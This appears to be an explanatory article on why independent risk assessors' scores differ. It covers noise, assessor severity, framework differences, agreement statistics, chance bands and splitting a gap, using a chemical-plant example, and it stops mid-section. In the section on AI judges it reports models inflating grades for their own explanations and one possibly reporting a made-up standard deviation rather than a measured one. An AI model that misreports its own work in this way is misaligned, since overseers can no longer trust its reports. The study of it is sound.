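# Disagreement between independent risk assessors: framework differences, real conflict and escalation to human reviewers

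## What can a gap between two risk scores mean?

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The result is often a score. For example, a security analyst rates a software flaw from 0 to 10, or an engineer rates the damage that a leaking tank could do. When much depends on the result, organisations tend to ask two or more assessors to score the risk separately, and the scores frequently differ. The difference may be due to chance, to the assessors measuring different things, or to a conflict about the facts in which at least one of them is wrong. The right response depends on the cause, which no one can identify from the scores alone.

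### Terms and an example

An *assessor* is a person, panel, agency or AI system that gives a risk score. A *dimension* is the aspect of risk being scored, such as the likelihood of an accident or the severity of the harm. An assessor's *framework* is everything that governs how the assessor turns evidence into a score: the definitions, the evidence the assessor will admit, the items on the scoring sheet and their weights, the scale, and the standard of proof. Parts of it may be unwritten. A *gap* is the difference between two assessors' scores for the same case on the same dimension.

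In an invented example, assessors A and B score the severity of a possible leak from a chemical plant's storage tank from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. A gives 4 and B gives 7. Local rules require an evacuation plan for a score of 6 or more, so the plant needs a plan if B is right but not if A is. Scores of 1 and 4 would also be three points apart, but neither would require a plan. If the scores were 5 and 6, the one-point gap would affect whether the plant needed one.

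Gaps like this one also occur in assessments of real plants. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a European exercise in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant from the same documents. For the rupture of one pressurised tank, one team calculated that the gas could kill up to 570 metres away, while another calculated 3,800 metres. A planner drawing the inner safety zone around the plant would have produced a very different map depending on which team the authorities had hired.

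### One label, several quantities

A and B both used the word "severity", but they may not have scored the same quantity. One might have scored the injuries to expect from a typical leak, and the other those from the worst leak imaginable. Lauridsen and colleagues found that the teams at the ammonia plant meant different things by "catastrophic event" or "likely event", and that several teams changed their categories from one project to the next.

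Assessors can interpret a metric differently even when it has an official definition. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard for rating software flaws. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and asked what the Availability metric covers. According to the official guide, it covers the performance and operation of the affected service but not the availability of data. 74 respondents chose that answer, while 112 thought that data counted too. Around 30% had never read the documentation. Two analysts who interpret the metric differently could believe the same things about a flaw and still score its Availability differently, and a reader couldn't tell why from the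 scores alone.

The meaning of "failure" caused a similar problem in the American space shuttle programme. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, discusses the turbine blades in the main engines. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure. The shuttle's certifiers had come to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed, although many blades had cracked.

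### Five sources of a gap

Researchers who study how people label text have sorted the causes of disagreement in several ways. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts them into differences among the raters, problems in the item, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts them into data, task and annotator, and separates systematic from random variation within each. Both mostly classify disagreement by where the variation enters. Someone who has to act on two risk scores is better served by asking what would make the gap disappear, and classifying gaps that way gives five sources.

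*Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements that should be identical. At the plant, B might give a 7 on a Friday evening to a file that B would have scored 5 on Monday morning. Olivier Sibony, a co-author of the book *Noise*, told McKinsey Quarterly that some variety of opinion is welcome, but that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* lists workload and data-entry errors among the causes of noise in scoring the risk that prisoners will reoffend.

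Noise is easiest to see when one assessor scores the same case twice. Nine months after their survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the respondents to score two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Some may have learned something in the meantime, so the changes may not all be noise. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similarly uncertain case. Microsoft had published two flaws with identical descriptions and rated one "Critical" and the other "Medium", but the short public descriptions may conceal a real difference. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist explains that noise is a statistical property of many judgements and can't be detected in a single one. A's 4 and B's 7 are therefore not evidence of noise until someone knows how much such scores vary when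 repeated. Averaging enough repeated scores would remove the part of the gap that comes from noise.

An assessor's *severity* is a steady tendency to score higher than others do, and its opposite is *leniency*. (The word "severity" also refers to how severe a harm is, which is a dimension.) B might score every leak about two points higher than other assessors would, whatever the plant. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of the book, gives the example of two judges in one courthouse, one tough and one lenient, who sentence the same ten defendants. The book counts the difference between such judges as part of noise. It is useful to separate this difference from other noise, because a steady tendency is visible across many cases and can be subtracted once its size is known.

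Severity also differs from *bias*, which is an assessor's average error relative to the truth. Severity is relative to other assessors, so B can be both severe and correct if everyone else underrates leaks. Kahneman told Nesterak that the mean squared error of a set of judgements equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. If B's scores lie on average 2 points above the truth and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, and most of it comes from bias.

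A *framework difference*, which some writers call methodological divergence, arises when the assessors' definitions, items, weights or standards differ. For example, A might count only injuries inside the plant's fence while B also counts those in the village beside it. The gap would close if both scored again under one framework. Vague wording produces such gaps even when everyone uses the same form. The Bureau of Justice Assistance contrasts asking whether a prisoner is a "social isolate" with recording whether the prisoner received any visits. Each officer has to decide what "social isolate" means. An officer who always applies the same definition is in effect using a private framework, while one whose definition changes from case to case adds noise.

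With *unequal evidence*, the assessors would give the same score if they had the same file. A might have last year's inspection report while B has one from last week that mentions corrosion. This is easy to confuse with a framework difference, because a framework includes rules about which evidence is admissible. If A has the new report but sets it aside because A accepts only published documents, the frameworks differ. If A never received it, the disagreement comes from unequal evidence, and sending A the report would resolve it. Equal access is hard to arrange in practice. The organisers of the ammonia exercise gave all seven teams the same plant documents and circulated the answers to their questions, but the teams used different databases for the failure rates of pipes and tanks, and some took different numbers from the same database.

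The last possibility is *substantive conflict*, in which the assessors hold incompatible beliefs about the case. A and B might read the same file and use the same definitions, yet A believes that the wall around the tank would contain the spill and B believes that it would crack. The closest example from the ammonia plant is a scenario in which a ship's tank ruptures and spills refrigerated ammonia onto water. Every team expected some of the ammonia to dissolve and some to evaporate, but they differed widely on the proportions, and Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the science was not yet settled. The teams' estimates of the lethal distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Their models also differed, so conflicting beliefs do not explain the whole range, but agreeing on definitions would not have resolved how much ammonia dissolves.

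Several of these sources can contribute to one gap, some widening it and others narrowing it. For the rupture of one ten-inch pipe, the teams' estimates ran from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. The team with the highest estimate had counted only 10 metres of pipe, where three others counted 800 or 900. The shorter length alone should have put its estimate among the lowest, but the team also assigned a large figure to damage from external impact. Differences can also cancel out. If A and B had both given the leak a 5, they might still have disagreed about what to count and about whether the wall would hold.

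Finding the item on which two scores differ does not settle what the gap means either. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* includes a flaw that received different severity levels from the security company Wordfence and the US National Vulnerability Database. They differed on one metric, whether the attack needs some action by a human victim. They may have disagreed about how the attack works, or they may have agreed on that and disagreed about what counts as an action. When Wunder and colleagues asked about attacks that plant malicious code on a web page to target its visitors, 58% of respondents said user interaction was required, and some explicitly argued about whether just visiting the page counts.

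### What independence requires

Comparing two scores in this way assumes that they come from two separate judgements. Two assessors are *independent* when neither has seen the other's score and each has reached a judgement separately. If A knows that B gave a 7, A's score is partly a response to B's. In practice, assessors are often not independent. Most of the CVSS users in the survey by Wunder and colleagues consulted a coworker when they were unsure, and half searched the internet or looked up the ratings of similar flaws. Two analysts who copy the same earlier rating will give the same score, but their agreement reflects only one judgement.

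Assessors who have never met can also lack full independence. Two engineers who took the same course, or two AI systems whose training data overlap, may share a mistaken belief and so make the same error on a case. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) explains that a majority vote removes random mistakes because workers who err rarely and independently will seldom err on the same item, but that the vote confirms an error when workers have a shared reason to make it.

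Suppose the errors of A and B each have variance σ² and correlation ρ. The gap these errors produce has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the error in the average of the two scores has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the error variance. If ρ is 0.8, the gap has only a fifth of the variance it would have between independent assessors, while the average keeps 90% of the error variance of a single score. Close agreement between assessors with a common background is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and a large gap between them is more surprising than the same gap between independent assessors.

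### Two opposite mistakes

People explaining a gap can wrongly dismiss a real conflict as "just methodology". Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring a rocket's failure rate to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that there was "a difference in philosophy", with crewed programmes relying on engineering judgement where others used numerical probabilities.

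Feynman had two answers. First, the officials claimed to have stopped relying on the historical record, but their own argument appealed to it. Second, if the method was engineering judgement, the engineers' judgement should have been close to the managers', but it differed by a factor of a thousand. Neither answer depends on hindsight, although he was writing after the accident, when the managers' figure was easy to doubt. The two groups held incompatible beliefs about how often the same vehicle would be lost. The equivalent at the chemical plant would be an official who notes that A and B "use different methods" and closes the file, while B has good reason to think that the wall will crack.

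The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in what two scores measure as a disagreement about risk. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several systems for scoring software flaws, including CVSS, which rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Agreement between the two was 0.00 on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A flaw can be severe but unlikely to be exploited, so there was little reason to expect the scores to match. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also concludes that such disagreement need not mean either system is wrong.

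The share of apparent disagreements that are harmless in this way depends on the task, but it can be large. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of online comments labelled for toxic reasoning, the annotators reviewed the cases where their answers differed. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences came from different readings of a comment, which the annotators still recognised as valid.

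If people at the plant made this mistake, A's supporters would call B alarmist, B's would call A complacent, and a panel might needlessly spend weeks re-examining the tank. Both assessors expect the same leak to injure the same people, and they differ only over whether the score should include the villagers. The authority that wrote the evacuation rule has to say whose injuries it meant the rule to cover, because inspecting the tank can't settle that question.

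## How large a gap arises when assessors use the same framework?

Even if assessors A and B at the chemical plant have the same file, definitions and scoring sheet, their scores for the leak may still differ. An organisation can measure how much such scores usually differ by giving several assessors the same cases, keeping them from conferring and comparing their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a *noise audit* in their book *Noise*. Their best-known example comes from a large insurance company.

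### The insurance audit

The company's own staff wrote the cases, which Kahneman described as routine ones about insuring financial firms against fraud, in a talk excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums for such risks, priced each case. (Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number as 48.) Kahneman told Freakonomics that the measure of disagreement was the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of the two. For example, premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the result is 55%.

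The median difference between underwriters was also 55%. The company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on a claim, differed by a median of 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The executives had expected about 10%. Arnold Kling notes in his Econlib review that most of the 828 executives from other industries surveyed for the book had expected about the same. An investment firm later ran a similar test, giving all its analysts the same company accounts and asking for a valuation. The firm expected them to apply the same methods, but Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that two analysts differed by 44% on average.

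These percentages describe sums of money, so they can't be converted into points on a 10-point severity scale. The size of the differences surprised the leadership of both firms, which suggests that people who run a scoring system are poor judges of how noisy it is.

In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Sibony argues that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out: an insurer that prices some policies too high and others too low makes two costly mistakes, even if the average price is right. The economist Steven Levitt was less worried about noise in criminal sentencing. He told Kahneman in the Freakonomics interview that he would hardly mind a random sentence of three to seven years instead of a certain five, and Kahneman replied that most people would find such a lottery unfair. Risk scores are more like the insurance case, because an unnecessary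 evacuation plan at one plant doesn't help people living beside another plant that should have had one.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The 55% combines several kinds of variation. To separate them, write the score that assessor j gives to case i on occasion k as a sum:

score = mᵢ + Lⱼ + Pᵢⱼ + Oᵢⱼₖ

Here mᵢ is the average score that all the assessors would give case i. Lⱼ is the severity of assessor j, which is negative if j is lenient. Pᵢⱼ is any further departure that recurs every time j scores this case, and Oᵢⱼₖ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

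*Level noise* is the spread of L among assessors, *stable pattern noise* is the spread of P, and *occasion noise* is the spread of O. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's equation for how these combine, in which the square of total noise equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise. They count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so the total has three parts if occasion noise is separated from stable pattern noise.

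Invented scores for three possible leaks at the plant show how the parts add up in a gap.

| Leak | A's score | B's score | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Ten-inch pipe | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Loading valve | 5 | 7 | 2 |

B scores two points higher than A on average, which is the difference in their severity. B scores the tank three points higher, so that difference leaves one point unexplained. If the extra point disappears when both assessors score the tank again a month later, having forgotten their first answers, it was probably occasion noise. If it comes back each time they rescore the tank, it is a stable pattern. Three leaks are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same with 300.

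American asylum decisions illustrate level noise. Marketplace's *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise* (2021), an excerpt from the book, cites a study of cases randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Without random assignment, the second judge might have had stronger applicants. The same excerpt illustrates occasion noise with software developers who estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

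Each judge's consistent reactions to certain kinds of case are harder to notice. Kahneman told Contagious that judges who see the same series of cases rank them in different orders. One judge reacts most strongly to crimes against old people, another to the mistreatment of children. Kahneman's book *Noise* concludes that such interactions between judge and case usually produce more noise than differences in the judges' overall severity.

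Calling a stable pattern "noise" makes sense for an insurer that wants its underwriters to be interchangeable. It is less helpful to someone interpreting one particular gap, because a stable pattern has a cause, and only occasion noise is strictly chance. B may score tanks high because B reads "severity" as the worst case whenever a tank is involved, which would be a private framework. Or B may believe that the walls around tanks crack, which would be a substantive conflict with anyone who believes that the walls hold.

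### What the agreement statistics measure

Researchers were measuring this kind of variation long before the book appeared. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the medical literature and finds that researchers discuss noise under other names. A common one is *inter-rater reliability*, or how consistently different assessors score the same cases. Several statistics measure it, and they can give very different values for the same data.

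Suppose A gives five plants the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and B gives the same plants 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. They rank the plants identically, but each of B's scores is two points higher.

*Cohen's kappa* compares how often two assessors give identical scores with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed share of identical scores. The chance share, pₑ, is the share expected if each assessor used each score as often as before but assigned the scores to plants at random. A and B never give the same score, so pₒ is 0. They would agree by chance on 12% of plants, which makes kappa −0.14. The size of a disagreement does not count in this calculation. If B had been only one point higher on some of the plants, pₒ would still be 0.

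*Weighted kappa* takes the size into account by assigning each pair of scores a penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

The share of cases that A scores i and B scores j is oᵢⱼ, the share expected by chance is eᵢⱼ, and the penalty is wᵢⱼ, often the squared difference (i − j)². For the five plants the average penalty is 4, against 8 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.5. Different penalties would give a different value. The usual penalties depend only on the distance between scores, so scores of 5 and 6 incur the smallest penalty above zero, even though under the local rule whether a plant needs an evacuation plan depends on which of the two it gets.

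Both versions of kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all cases belong in one category. If A and B each call 95 of 100 plants "high risk", and they agree on 90 of those plants but on none of the "low risk" ones, they agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement would be 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative, at −0.05. With the same 90% agreement and an even split between high and low, kappa would be 0.8. Some researchers therefore use the *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK), which for k categories is (k·pₒ − 1)/(k − 1). With two categories and 90% agreement, it is 0.8 regardless of the split. But PABAK would be just as high for two assessors who labelled nearly everything "high risk" without reading the files.

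The ordinary correlation coefficient for the five plants is 1, its maximum, because adding a constant to B's scores does not change a correlation. A report of the correlation alone would not show that B is two points more severe than A on every plant.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. It exists in several versions, two of which matter here:

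ICC for consistency = σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_residual)

ICC for absolute agreement = σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_level + σ²_residual)

The residual variance contains pattern and occasion noise. Only the formula for absolute agreement includes the variance in assessors' severity, σ²_level. For the five plants, the ICC is 1 for consistency and 0.56 for absolute agreement, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

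Either version of the ICC also depends on how much the cases vary. If the residual variance is 0.09 and the assessors do not differ in severity, the ICC is 0.98 across plants whose true scores have a variance of 3.91, but 0.5 across nearly identical tanks whose true scores have a variance of 0.09. The assessors are equally precise in both settings. A low ICC can therefore mean that the assessors are erratic or that the cases hardly differ.

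### How much of a gap can be chance?

All these statistics describe a whole set of scores. The *standard error of measurement*, s, is more useful for interpreting a single gap. It is the standard deviation of the scores that one assessor would give if they scored the same case many times. If A and B have the same s and their errors are independent, the variances of the errors add up to 2s², as in the earlier formula with ρ = 0, so the standard deviation of the gap is √2 × s.

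If s is 0.3 for the plant, the standard deviation of the gap is 1.41 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the errors are roughly normal, 95% of chance gaps fall within 1.96 × 0.42 = 0.83 points of zero, a range called the *chance band*. A's 4 and B's 7 differ by 3 points, more than three times 0.83, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This conclusion depends heavily on the 0.3. An organisation that knows only the reliability of its scores can estimate the standard error from them, since s equals the standard deviation of all the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If the plant scores have a standard deviation of 2, different reliabilities produce these bands:

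| Reliability | Standard error (s) | 95% band for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.28 | ±0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | ±1.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | ±2.48 |
| 0.70 | 1.10 | ±3.04 |

An s of 0.3 thus assumes very consistent assessors. A three-point gap would still fall outside the band at a reliability of 0.80, but just inside it at 0.70.

Rounding also widens the band. If A and B can give only whole numbers, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 to each score. If s is 0.3 before rounding, the band grows from 0.83 to about 1.15, so a one-point gap would fall within it.

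A gap outside the band rules out different explanations depending on how s was estimated. The simplest way to estimate s is to have assessors score the same cases twice, take the standard deviation of the differences and divide it by √2. This s reflects only occasion noise, so a gap outside the band could still come from severity, a stable pattern, different frameworks, unequal evidence or a substantive conflict. An s calculated from the spread among many assessors, as in the insurance audit, also includes level and pattern noise. The band is then wider, and a gap outside it is unusual even among colleagues who routinely disagree. Both estimates are too low if the assessors remember their earlier scores or have seen one another's.

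A band for two assessors is too narrow for the most extreme pair in a larger group. Seven assessors form 21 pairs, and the widest gap will often exceed 0.83 points by chance. Statistical tables for the range of seven normal values give a 95% limit of 4.17 × s, or 1.25 points when s is 0.3. Similarly, an authority that checks 200 pairs of scores should expect about ten to fall outside the 95% band by chance. This is one reason an organisation may choose a different threshold for sending cases to a reviewer.

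Two assessors can differ consistently even when the gap between them on a given case falls inside the band. If B is always half a point more severe than A, most of their individual gaps will look like chance. Over 25 shared cases, however, the average gap has a standard error of 0.42/√25 = 0.08, so a consistent half-point difference will be easy to detect.

### Agreement among working assessors

Few organisations know their own standard error, so it helps to look at how well assessors agree in practice. PROBAST is a well-studied checklist for assessing studies of medical prediction models, which estimate, for example, a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. Assessors answer questions, use the answers to rate each of four domains for *risk of bias* (the risk that flaws in a study have distorted its results), and then rate the study overall.

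More than 30 experts, working in 27 pairs, used PROBAST to make 2,167 assessments of 760 models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. Before the pairs discussed their ratings, the PABAK for their overall ratings was 0.82 for studies that developed a model and 0.78 for studies that tested one. A PABAK of 0.82 means that paired experts gave identical ratings to about 91% of models if there are two rating categories, or 88% if there are three.

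Agreement was lower on the domains and individual questions than on the overall rating. The checklist's rules help explain this. An assessor who rates any domain as high risk must normally rate the study as high risk overall, and most prediction studies have at least one serious flaw. One assessor may object to the sample size and another to how the researchers recorded outcomes, and both will rate the study as high risk. When the pairs met, they changed some of their answers to individual questions but never an overall rating. Agreement on the overall rating therefore overstates how closely assessors agree on a particular dimension.

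Other groups have agreed much less when using the same checklist. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* collected PROBAST ratings from 139 systematic reviews and found low agreement between assessors. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, six raters assessed 20 studies before a training session and 22 after it. Before the training, one rater's judgements about how studies had chosen their participants scored 0.73 for agreement with the group's eventual consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement, while four others scored between 0.15 and 0.26. The researchers concluded that raters need intensive training and written rules for the specific subject to apply the checklist consistently.

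The COVID-19 experts had decided together in advance how to handle certain questions, which may be why their assessments agreed more closely. The studies also used different statistics and different material, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the same checklist can clearly produce different levels of agreement. Assessors filled in what the framework left unwritten in different ways until someone wrote more of it down.

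High agreement can also come from a lack of independence. Kahneman told Freakonomics about a psychologist advising universities on admissions. Readers there graded an applicant's essay on the front page and then passed it to a colleague. The psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back so the colleague would not see it. The staff said they used to do that but stopped because there was too much disagreement.

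Trained professionals who evaluate the same person separately often disagree. In *Field Reliability Influences Field Validity*, Gowensmith, Murrie and colleagues (2017) studied people whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity and whom several evaluators had assessed for release from hospital. Patients released after their evaluators had disagreed were more likely to return to hospital than patients whose evaluators had agreed. Disagreement probably arose more often in the difficult cases, and an administrator who treated it as noise and averaged the assessments would have lost a useful warning.

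Noise can also distort conclusions drawn from many scores. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined human answers to two sets of questions used to test AI systems. It found enough level and pattern noise to change the measured performance of people and of ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant margin.

### Steady differences caused by a role

An assessor's severity may depend on their role as well as their temperament. In many American trials, the prosecution and the defence each hire an expert to score how likely an offender is to commit another crime. If the prosecution's expert gives the higher score, the lawyers may have looked for a severe expert, or the expert may have come to favour the side that pays them.

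Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files with two standard risk instruments. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. Because the researchers assigned the sides, lawyers could not have picked experts who suited them.

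The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores on each side were normally distributed and that far apart, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Scores still varied a lot among experts on the same side, so many defence experts must have given higher scores than some prosecution experts.

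This result makes severity hard to correct for, because the same person might be severe in one trial and lenient in the next. An expert's average over past work for both sides could therefore look neutral. The relevant comparison is between roles, and it also applies outside the courts. In the plant example, A may be working for the plant's owner and B for the village council, and each may believe that any competent engineer would give the score they did.

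### Steady differences between AI judges and people

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five large language models explain why types of merchant, such as grocery stores and telemarketers, differ in their risk of fraud and disputed payments. The same five models then graded all five sets of explanations on a 10-point scale, and 26 payments experts graded them using the same criteria. The grades measure the quality of the explanations, not the merchants' risk, so a high grade means the judge was lenient.

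The AI judges graded 0.46 points higher than the experts on average, and higher in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and author. When the researchers hid the names of the models that had written the explanations, the average difference was still 0.43, so recognising a model's name accounts for little of it.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. The experts' grades for each model's explanations had standard deviations between 0.67 and 0.88, so the average of 26 experts has a standard error of at most 0.17. The AI grades appear to vary even less. For example, GPT-5.1's grade for the explanations by Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 9.02, with a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs. Wang and colleagues describe these runs as independent, but they instructed each judge model to carry out the ten passes itself and compute the standard deviation. If a model did all of this in one reply, it may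 have made up the 0.12 rather than measured it.

The judges also vary widely around the average of 0.46, most clearly when they grade their own explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for its own explanations were 1.14 points higher than the experts', Grok 4's were 1.03 higher, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were 0.20 higher, and GPT-5.1's were within 0.01. Subtracting 0.46 from every grade would leave Gemini's self-grades 0.68 points too high and make GPT-5.1's 0.47 points too low.

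Wang and colleagues also compared each judge with the average of the other four, and by this measure GPT-5.1 graded itself 0.33 points too low. An organisation without the 26 experts might have trusted the AI majority and raised that grade, moving it away from the experts' view. Comparing judges with one another shows only their relative severity. If all five were too generous by the same amount, none would deviate from the others' average.

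It is also possible that the experts were too strict. Wang and colleagues used four years of transaction data to test whether the models had assigned merchant types to the right risk levels, but the data can't show whether an explanation deserved an 8 or a 9.

### When to subtract an average difference

Subtracting a known difference in severity is attractive because it needs only arithmetic. If B scores two points higher than A on average over many leaks, taking two points off B's scores makes them comparable with A's. For the storage tank, B's 7 becomes a 5, the gap shrinks from three points to one, and the plant no longer needs an evacuation plan.

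The correction is harmless if B only uses the scale differently. Suppose A and B expect the same number of injuries from each leak, but A scores a leak with ten injuries as a 4 and B scores it as a 6. Subtracting two points from B's scores then converts them to A's scale without losing any information about the plant. The local rule requires a plan at 6, so whether to convert to A's scale or B's depends on which one the people who wrote the rule had in mind.

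The best estimate of the difference between A and B comes from leaks that both have scored, or from cases assigned at random, as in the asylum courts. If B usually inspects older plants, B's average will be higher because those plants are more dangerous, and a correction would remove the real difference in danger along with any severity on B's part. The estimate also becomes more precise with more cases. If the gaps between A's and B's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average gap is half a point with four shared cases and a tenth of a point with 100.

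Even a well-estimated average gap may not apply to a particular case. The gap might be close to zero for minor leaks and four points for major ones, because A rarely uses the top of the scale. Subtracting two points would then be wrong for both. An assessor's severity can also change with the employer, as it did among the forensic experts, or with a new version of an AI model. Plotting the gaps against leak size, and separately for each employer or model version, would reveal most of these problems.

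None of these checks protects an assessor who is severe for a good reason. B may score tanks higher than everyone else because B has seen walls like this one crack and the others have not. The difference will be consistent and well estimated, but adjusting for it would remove B's warning. If an official had dismissed the shuttle engineers' estimates as habitual pessimism and divided them by a thousand to correct for it, the official would have got the managers' figure.

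Evidence from outside the group of assessors can show whether an assessor who gives higher scores is too severe or has judged the risk well. If past leaks injured about as many people as B predicted, and more than A predicted, then A's scores need correcting. Records of serious accidents are usually too sparse for this comparison, and an authority may have to decide on the tank before it knows who is right. It can at least record B's original 7 and B's reason for it next to the adjusted 5, so that the people who decide about the evacuation plan can see that B expected the wall to crack.

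## How much of a gap comes from scope, measurement and weighting?

When neither chance nor the assessors' usual severity can explain the size of a gap, differences between their frameworks may explain it. Many assessors score several items, such as the amount of chemical in a tank, and combine the item scores using weights. Two combined scores can differ in *scope* (which items are included), *measurement* (how the assessor scores each item) and *weight* (how much each item counts). If both assessors disclose their items, item scores and weights, anyone can calculate how much of the gap comes from scope, measurement and weight.

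### Splitting the gap at the plant

Suppose A and B reached their scores of 4 and 7 for the storage tank as follows. A higher item score means a more severe leak, so B's 9 for emergency response means B expects help to arrive late.

| Item | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity stored | 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| People nearby | 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Emergency response | not included | 0 | 9 | 0.2 |
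| Weighted total | 4 | | 7 | |

To split the three-point gap, start with A's total and replace one part of A's framework at a time with B's:

1. Replace A's item scores with B's, keeping A's equal weights. The total becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.0, so measurement accounts for 2.0 points.
2. Replace the relative weights. B gives people nearby three times the weight of the quantity stored, which means weights of 0.25 and 0.75 when there are only two items. The total becomes 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 7 = 6.5, so weight accounts for 0.5 points.
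3. Add emergency response with its weight of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the other two items together. The total becomes 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.0, so scope accounts for the last 0.5 points.

Most of the gap comes from the item scores, which also determine whether the plant needs an evacuation plan. Local rules require one at an overall score of 6 or more. With A's items and weights, A's item scores give 4 and B's give 6.0. With B's items and weights, A's scores for the two shared items give 5.4 and B's give 7. Either way, the plant needs a plan if B's item scores are right but not if A's are. The authority could therefore agree on a standard set of items and weights and still not know whether to require the plan.

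The authority can narrow the question further by changing one of B's scores at a time. If B adopts A's 5 for people nearby, B's total falls to 5.8 and the plant no longer needs a plan. If B instead adopts A's 3 for the quantity stored, the total falls only to 6.6. Under B's weights, the authority should therefore first ask why A and B scored the people nearby differently.

The size of each part depends on the order of the replacements. If emergency response is added first, A's original items share a weight of 0.8, and the total rises from 4 to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0. Scope then accounts for 1 point, twice as much as before. Replacing the item scores afterwards adds only 1.6 points, because the items that change have a combined weight of 0.8 instead of 1.

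| Order of replacement | Measurement | Weight | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement, weight, scope | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scope, measurement, weight | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Average over all six orders | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The split depends on the order of calculation, and no order gives the true one. The Shapley value, which averages over every possible order, treats the three parts alike, but it is still a convention. In this example measurement is the largest part in every order, so the authority can rely on that conclusion, but not on a claim that scope accounts for a sixth of the gap, since a different order makes it a third.

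### Six ratings of the same companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) made a similar calculation on a much larger scale. It studied ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which investors use to choose companies that, for example, pollute less or treat their staff better. Six raters had rated the same 924 companies in 2014: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI.

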